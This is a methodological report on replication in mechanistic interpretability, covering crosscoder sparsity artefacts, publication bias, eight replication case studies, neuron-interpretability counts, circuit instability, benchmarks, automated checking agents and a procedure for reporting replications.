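Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that diverse evidence should be understood by which rival explanations it rules out, rather than by whether its sources are independent. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He first thought the movement might be specific to that plant, but pollen from other plants moved too. He then saw the same movement in powdered minerals, which ruled out a vital force in living matter. These experiments shared most of their conditions, so a flaw in one could easily have affected the others. Jean Perrin could still use them, along with later ones, to argue that the movement comes from inside the liquid, because each ruled out a different rival explanation.

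Schupbach counts a new detection as adding diversity if the favoured hypothesis would explain the result well and some remaining rival would instead explain a failure to get it, regardless of how different the experiment looks. In the Bayesian example, the third team's different method was valuable because the team would probably find nothing if the artefact explained the first two reports.

His account fits the concept injection studies well. Tests on Gemma and Qwen ruled out the idea that only Anthropic's training produces the effect. They didn't rule out that an injection simply pushes a model towards writing the injected word, since that could happen in any model. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues addressed this possibility with a much smaller change than testing another model. They stopped the injection before asking the question and had the model choose a number from a shuffled list.

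An experiment designed to separate two explanations may still fail to do so. In Lederman and Mahowald's transcript test, for example, the two prompts also differed greatly in length. And researchers can't design an experiment to rule out an explanation they haven't thought of.

*Verdict Tier 4*, part of a scheme for grading interpretability claims, sets a stricter standard. It requires methods that don't fail for the same reasons, and lowers a claim's grade if the methods turn out to share a hidden assumption. Agreement between two ways of patching activations would count as closer to replication, because both assume the same causal model of an intervention. Schupbach would give such a variation more credit if it ruled out a rival explanation that researchers still took seriously. The stricter standard protects better against rival explanations that nobody has proposed.

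### Latents that seemed to belong to one model

Crosscoders provide a clear example of a shared artefact. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them at Anthropic and described the work as preliminary. One use is to find out what chat training changes in a model. The crosscoder reads the activations of the base model and the chat model together. Each latent has one activity f but two decoder directions, d_base and d_chat, one for rebuilding each model's activations. The sparsity penalty adds up, over all latents,

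f (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

If a latent's base direction has a length of zero, the crosscoder doesn't use that latent to rebuild the base model's activations. Researchers therefore took such a latent to be a concept that chat training had introduced. They measured this with

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

which is 0 for a latent found only in the base model, 0.5 for one with equal lengths and 1 for one found only in the chat model.

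*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) identifies two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. In a simplified example, suppose that whenever a latent has an activity of 1, the chat model's activations contain 1 unit of its concept and the base model's contain 0.2. For an amount c, training chooses the decoder length d that minimises

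(c − d)² + λd

The best length is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the chat direction has length 0.8 and the base direction has length zero, so the latent gets a Δ of 1 even though the base model contains a fifth as much of the concept as the chat model.

The other is latent decoupling. If a concept is equally strong in both models, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared latent or with a separate latent for each model. A shared latent with an activity of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Separate latents for the chat and base models have a penalty of 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0), which is also 2. The loss doesn't favour the shared latent, so the crosscoder can split the concept, and the chat model's latent then looks new.

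To see whether this happens in practice, Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with this loss on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. It had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model. For each one, they found the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations and divided it by the best multiple for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

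They also calculated separate ratios for the part of the activations that the crosscoder rebuilds and the part it misses. Complete shrinkage should leave the concept in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder misses, while decoupling should leave it in the rebuilt part, because other latents have supplied it. Most of the supposedly chat-only latents showed one problem or both. Crosscoders that Kissane and colleagues had trained separately with the same kind of loss showed similar effects, so the two teams' agreement came at least partly from the loss.

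Minder and colleagues then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active latents across a batch of inputs. It has no direct penalty on decoder length, and splitting a concept across two latents uses two of the limited active slots instead of one. Both problems almost disappeared. The remaining chat-only latents included ones for false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request, so chat training does seem to add some features.

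Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had already reported a warning sign in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, where latents exclusive to one model tended to fire often and on unrelated things. But more runs with the original loss couldn't have shown what was wrong. The way the penalty works is reason to set s well above 0.1 for this finding, which lowers the limit on how much evidence any number of such crosscoders can provide.

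### Evidence that does not add up

The Bayesian calculation requires the reports to be about the same claim. Stegenga (2009) objects in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* that different kinds of evidence usually disagree and may not be comparable. Doctors, for example, tend to believe that influenza spreads by contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances. Many virologists think it can also spread through the air, based on animal experiments, mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane. When the UK Department of Health issued guidance on masks, it cited the "balance of evidence" without explaining how it had weighed these sources.

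Research on how language models add numbers has the same problem. Kantamneni and Tegmark support the helix partly with a change in the score of GPT-J's correct answer, while Ameisen and colleagues support lookup entries partly with a changed last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer. These results have no common scale, and the two accounts may not conflict. Stegenga's objection therefore holds here, because multiplying the strengths of the two results as evidence would make no sense.

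The variety is still useful. Kuorikoski and Marchionni argue in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena* that different sources help researchers control for the likely errors of particular methods. For example, Haiku's lookup entries could be an artefact of training sparse transcoders. Nikankin's team found similar rules in neurons without using transcoders, which makes an artefact less likely, even though their models were different. We can see this without a common scale. Disagreement can be useful too. Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) note that a failure of robustness is sometimes more valuable than a success. In the addition case, disagreement suggested an experiment that would test both accounts in one model.

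### Results that nobody publishes

The calculation also assumes that readers hear about every attempt. Suppose ten teams independently test a false finding, each has a 0.1 probability of getting it by chance, and only successes appear in print. The probability of at least two successes is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26

Suppose also that a true finding always gets two published reports, after which other teams don't write theirs up. Two reports then multiply the odds by only 1/0.26, or about 3.8, and the finding has a probability of 49% instead of 96%. If five teams had tried, the probability would be 75%. These figures don't account for any artefact the teams share.

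Selection also happens within a single paper. The open-model teams repeated the Dallas example, which came from the quarter or so of prompts that Anthropic's method had explained well in Haiku. Their agreement is good evidence about prompts of that kind, but little evidence about the other three-quarters. Stegenga similarly argues that agreement in the history of science is easier to see in retrospect because historians concentrate on successes.

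Some unpublished results are successful replications. Arditi's group didn't write up its Othello results because they matched Huben's. Once a claim is well known, a failure to replicate it may be easier to publish than another confirmation, so the overall direction of publication bias is unclear. Nobody knows how many attempts went unpublished for the eight cases in this report. The number is likely to grow as AI systems make replication easier, because a team can now run many attempts and report only one.

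### The eight cases compared

The table lists the main things the teams had in common and the highest level at which they broadly agreed: an observation, a causal effect or an explanation.

| Case | What the teams shared | Level of agreement | Rival explanation that the agreement removed or weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First SAE papers, 2023 | Conjecture's report, which Sharkey co-wrote and Bricken had commented on; the Pile; the kind of loss | Causal effect, for selected latents | The result depends on one layer type or training recipe |
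| SAEs with different seeds | Pythia-160M and the Pile in two studies; GPT-2 in others; mostly TopK training | Observation | Unstable latents are a quirk of one model |
| Othello | The original model or its design; layer 6 in the early SAE work; Nanda's advice | Causal effect for the board; observation for the SAEs | The board representation is an accident of one training run |
| SAEs and simple baselines | Gemma Scope; layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B; Nanda and Rajamanoharan in two studies | Observation that SAEs performed worse | SAEs lost because of one task or set of labels |
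| Circuit tracing | Anthropic's method and staff; in some cases its library and Google's transcoders | Causal effect, on the Dallas prompt | The result depends on Anthropic's code or closed models |
| Group arithmetic | The task and network design; discussions between two teams | Causal effect | The neurons' patterns are an accident of one training run |
| Emergent misalignment | Betley's discovery; similar advice datasets; Evans; one Llama SAE in two replications | Causal effect, stronger for adding a direction than for removing it | The direction exists only because of SAE training |
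| Concept injection | Lindsey's words and prompts; his advice on the Gemma study | Causal effect, in some models | Only Anthropic's training produces the effect |

Separate teams did not settle on the same detailed explanation in any of the eight cases. The group arithmetic studies came closest, but their most complete account came from one team's proofs and didn't fit all of that team's networks. In most cases, agreement ruled out the possibility that a result was peculiar to one team or one model. It did less to rule out artefacts of a shared method, because most later teams had kept the method.

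Personal links between teams mattered less than the table might make it seem. Nanda was connected to several cases, but his clearest effect on a result came from his advice to look at layer 6, which other researchers could check by trying another layer. A shared loss function is harder to notice because it can seem like part of the research question.

The best-supported finding in the table is probably that Othello models represent the board. In addition to the probes and interventions on separately trained models, a later study tested whether a probe could do well without the model tracking any disc flips. This addressed a rival explanation that more probes on more retrained models would not have tested.

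## How teams should compare methods and report differences

In 2023 a project at OpenAI judged about 2% of the neurons in a language model to be readable. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had worked on that project and is now at Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of the units in a newer model have one main job. Almost everything about the measurement had changed, so readers can't conclude from these two numbers alone that the first result failed to replicate or that models had become much easier to understand.

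### Two counts of readable neurons

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the first count. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and scored how well it accounted for the neuron's activity. Over 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3%, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. The project's best-known figure, 1.7%, would be about 5,200 neurons, so it presumably comes from a lower cutoff.

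Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, appeared on 15 October 2026. According to its figures, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Cammarata calls this audit preliminary and that a technical paper is still to come. He also went back to GPT-2 XL and, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, now thinks about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning, based on a random sample of 500.

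| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, GPT-2 XL | Cammarata, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit counted | Neuron | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| Criterion | Explanation accounts for the neuron's activity | One main meaning | One main job, with related offshoots allowed |
| Grader | GPT-4 | Cammarata with newer AI tools | Cammarata with newer AI tools |
| Share that passed | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

A pole is apparently either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. In GPT-2, a neuron's output can hardly go below zero, but each neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two signals, and the product can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. If a neuron is positive on legal terms and negative on recipes, counting neurons gives one unit with two meanings, while counting poles gives two units with one meaning each.

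The criterion for counting a neuron's meanings changed even more. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job that grew. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now asks what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead uses AI agents to sort the contexts that activate a neuron into clusters and explain each cluster separately. A simplified version found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. By that rule, "iy" and "do it yourself" might well count as two meanings.

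Cammarata's best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in the image classifier InceptionV1, which responds to both cats and cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that other pointed things, such as pool-table corners and the front of a bullet train, also activate it, and that round shapes inhibit it. The explanation is useful because it predicts how the neuron will respond to new images. But finding something that the items in a list share is easier than predicting the next item. Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which Italy produces. A clever grader could probably find a similar link in many random lists.

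IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. He also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete picture, an objection that would apply even if the 90% figure were exactly right. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could play a part in something quite different when it fires together with other neurons.

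The GPT-2 XL result is the closest to a fair comparison because the model is the same. Sampling error can't explain the rise, since a sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about plus or minus 4 percentage points. But both the criterion and the grader changed, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise came from each.

OpenAI released its 2023 explanations and scores, so researchers could fairly easily separate the effect of better tools from that of a changed criterion by grading the old and new explanations of the same 500 neurons by both criteria. If the new explanations predict activity much better, the tools have improved. If the old explanations also pass the new criterion, most of the rise came from the change in criterion. Graders should also see decoy sets that mix texts activating several different neurons, without knowing which sets are decoys. If they find one main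 job in half of the decoys, finding one in 70% of the real neurons is much less impressive. It would make sense to change the model only after these checks.

Other evidence for neurons as units doesn't rely on labels. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and they trace circuits directly on neurons. This supports Cammarata's view that a network's own parts are worth studying, but it doesn't show what share of the neurons a person could describe.

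### How much a circuit depends on the analyst

Even one team can get very different results from the same model by changing a setting. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* for EAP-IG, a leading method for finding circuits. A circuit here is a set of connections (edges) between a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task.

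EAP-IG uses pairs of prompts. In a clean prompt, Lisa and Sara go to the garden and Lisa gives a drink to someone. The corrupted prompt has a different name in place of the second "Lisa". If a is the activation an edge feeds into and m is the model's score on the task, the method estimates the effect of corrupting that edge as

(a on the corrupted prompt − a on the clean prompt) × ∂m/∂a

The gradient ∂m/∂a may change between the two prompts, so EAP-IG averages it over several steps from one to the other. It then selects the edges with the largest effects, adding more until they connect the input to the output.

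Méloux and colleagues ran the method on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of 20 edges that share 14 have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. They also measured circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

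| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn again from the same dataset | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New dataset from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The first row uses the bootstrap, which draws prompts at random from the original dataset until the new one is the same size. Some prompts appear several times, and about a third don't appear at all. This changes the circuits more than new data does because repeated prompts give the method less varied evidence. The last row isn't fully comparable with the others because the team didn't paraphrase the subject–verb agreement task. Circuits for that task had errors of about 0.75 in the instruction-tuned Llama model, so leaving it out probably lowers the average.

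The choice of settings mattered even more. For sentences like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", the team tried seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six had an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but the circuits ranged from 10 to 28 edges. Switching from the sum to the median when combining scores, with everything else fixed, reduced the circuit from 16 edges to 10 and its Jaccard index with the most typical circuit from 0.571 to 0.086. Neither circuit is preferable on error, so two teams could publish them as rival explanations and report the same accuracy.

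Some of this instability may come from circuits that don't work well. The GPT-2 circuits had lower errors and varied less. Méloux and colleagues also measured error on the same prompts they used to find the circuits, so we don't know how well the circuits would work on new prompts. They recommend that every circuit paper report the Jaccard index and the variation in error under the bootstrap, and justify its settings.

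Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, turns the variation into a filter. He starts with one attribution graph, prunes it with B different pairs of thresholds for nodes and edges, and gives each edge e the score

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

The consensus circuit consists of the edges with a score of 1. If each threshold setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is just the strictest graph. Parekh therefore combined strict node thresholds with loose edge thresholds, and the reverse.

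Across nine pruning settings, pairs of pruned graphs had an average Jaccard index of only 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B. The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined, but kept 81% and 89% of the full graph's total edge weight, respectively. Parekh then copied the consensus nodes' activations from a prompt with a different answer. On 20 prompts, this moved the output towards that answer by an average of 19.4, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of similar influence. Copying every node that survived pruning in at least one setting moved it by 34.2.

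The filter removes only one kind of arbitrary choice. All nine graphs come from the same transcoder, so an edge that exists because of the transcoder's sparsity penalty could appear in all nine. The prompts were also short factual completions. The best single setting for each prompt usually kept more edge weight than the consensus did, although nobody would know that setting in advance.

### Benchmarks and their limits

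Readers can't compare results if every team chooses its own test, so shared benchmarks help. SAEBench, from 2025, runs eight kinds of evaluation on more than 200 SAEs of different designs, covering reconstruction, automated labelling and practical uses such as making a model forget a topic. The rankings depend on the test. Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse than others on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity but are much better at keeping concepts separate.

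Reconstruction scores also need a simple baseline. *StefanHex's Shortform* replaced each activation with the centre of its nearest cluster, which amounts to a dictionary with a single active latent. This explained 72 to 87% of the variance, while SAEs often explain over 90%. A version that also used principal components did about as well as standard SAEs. An SAE that explains 85% of the variance may therefore capture little more than clustering does.

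The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), also from 2025, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model stores a particular variable. In the circuit track, a circuit's faithfulness is

(circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

so a circuit that matches the full model gets 1. MIB measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, which prevents a team from reporting only the size that suits its method. It then summarises the results in two ways. Suppose the full model scores 4, a circuit scores 5 and a fully ablated model scores 0. The circuit's faithfulness is 1.25. One summary rewards it for doing the task well, while the other penalises it for behaving differently from the model. Which is right depends on whether a team wants the parts that help with a task or an account of everything the model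 does.

Attribution methods such as EAP-IG did well in MIB's circuit track, but a method can rank highly on average performance and still return a different circuit when the prompts change. In the other track, SAE latents were no better than neurons, and a method that learns directions from labelled examples did best.

The organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, based a 2025 shared task on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and some improved on earlier results by combining several methods. Only one team, with two methods, entered the track for variables. Everyone used the same data and scoring code, so differences in the scores came from the methods. But a benchmark mistake like the wrong divisor that Cao and colleagues found in the Othello coverage score would affect every entry.

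### Automated checks

Comparing papers by hand takes time. In *The Story is Not the Science*, experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking one piece of interpretability research. The paper tests MechEvalAgent, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Code, on 30 projects. AI agents produced 20 of them, 10 replicating published work and 10 addressing open questions, and people wrote the other 10.

The system uses checklists to judge whether a project's claims match its results, whether the code runs and returns the same numbers, and whether the findings hold for new inputs or models. The agent that reruns the experiments can't read the original report, and another agent compares the two sets of results. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, partly because of a strict rule that counts a check as failed if it fails in any of three runs.

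MechEvalAgent's judgements matched the experts' more than 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, and 51 that they missed. When it couldn't run code, agreement dropped to about 45%. However, the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them checked each project, so there is no rate of agreement between experts to compare with the 80%.

In the acronym study, for example, a correlation of 0.66 became 0.72 on the rerun. The discrepancy led the evaluators to find that the research agent had calculated the correlation on only a subset of its examples, which a reader of the report couldn't have known. The report hadn't described the measurement well enough for someone else to repeat it, and the higher number doesn't make the original result better.

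*Mechanist* gives its agents a harder task, because they have to design a test of a published claim themselves. Human experts and the AI model Claude Opus 5 judged the attempts at 16 papers, and rated Mechanist more reliable at carrying out experiments than Claude Code or an earlier AI-scientist system. Mechanist's developers ran this comparison themselves. The scores measure how well the systems ran experiments, so a high score doesn't mean that the 16 claims are true.

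Mechanist can also vary the method, dataset or model to test whether a conclusion holds. If it doesn't, the system revises the hypothesis or the experiment and tries again until the result looks reliable or its budget runs out. This is sensible for exploration, but it creates the same selection problem as publishing only successful replications. Anyone who reports such a result should say how many versions the system tried.

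Agents can certify that code runs, that a number comes from the stated calculation, and that a result holds under particular changes, but not that the success criterion matches the claim. An agent checking whether Cammarata's neurons had "one main job" would still need someone to define a job. Agents also aren't fully independent of the work they check. *The Story is Not the Science* warns that an agent may recall a paper's conclusions from its training instead of deriving them from the experiment. MechEvalAgent and Mechanist both rely on Claude models, so if they agree, they may be making the same mistake.

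### A procedure for reporting a replication

These problems suggest a procedure that a small team could follow.

1. Write down the claim and what would count as success before running anything. The criterion should say which answers count, since studies of concept injection got different rates partly because some required the model to name the concept. This costs almost no computing time, but the team gives up the freedom to choose a flattering criterion later.

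2. Reproduce the original result before changing anything. When Arad's team reran the AxBench steering test at layer 31, the SAE score nearly tripled before they had applied their own method. Without that rerun, they would have credited the method with the whole gain. An expert may need a few hours to check existing code, and more if the original team didn't release it.

3. Change one factor at a time, starting with the cheapest. Testing different pruning thresholds added 0.19 seconds to each of Parekh's runs. Nanda's SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics card, so testing five training choices separately would take 60 hours. For a large cross-layer transcoder, a team may be able to afford only one change. Some factors also matter only in combination, and this step will miss them.

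4. Include a second seed and a model with random weights. If two runs by the same team share only 40% of their latents, another team shouldn't expect to match more. The report should name the matching coefficient, because an average similarity and a share above a threshold can differ widely. For an SAE, these two controls triple the training cost.

5. Publish a short list of differences, as Huben did three days after Anthropic's 2023 paper, and add what stayed the same. Readers need both lists to judge whether a shared artefact is possible. This takes some writing and no computing.

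6. Release the weights, the code and the failed runs. Storage is cheap, but tidying code takes time, and companies often won't release the weights of their best models. They could still publish the activations for a fixed set of texts, or run another team's test themselves.

7. Ask the original authors to check the report once the results are final. They can spot a wrong setting that nobody else would notice. If they advise on the design as well, the replication may inherit their choices, such as which layer to study. The check costs them time and may delay publication.

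Arditi's group described its Othello result only in a comment on Huben's post, but it could have filled in such a report. The entries below use what the two teams made public, plus one later result that supplies a missing control.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | SAE latents detect few features of single squares on the board |
| Success criterion | Number of features, out of 180, with a latent above an AUROC of 0.9 |
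| Reproduction | None mentioned; the target would be Huben's 9 of 180 |
| Changed | Li's original model, trained on 20 million games instead of 640,000; several dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties |
| Kept the same | Model design; layer 6 |
| Result | "Extremely similar", with no count |
| Seeds | Ten in Huben's study; none mentioned in the comment |
| Random model | Neither team; Karvonen's team later got a board reconstruction score of 0.08, against 0.95 for the trained model |
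| Released | Code, without a write-up of the runs |
| Original author's check | Huben replied and suggested a post listing the differences |

The group could have supplied the missing count with little extra work, because it had already trained its SAEs and needed only to run Huben's test on them. The entry for layer 6 requires no extra work, and it might have prompted someone to try another layer sooner. Switching layers is what later raised Huben's count.
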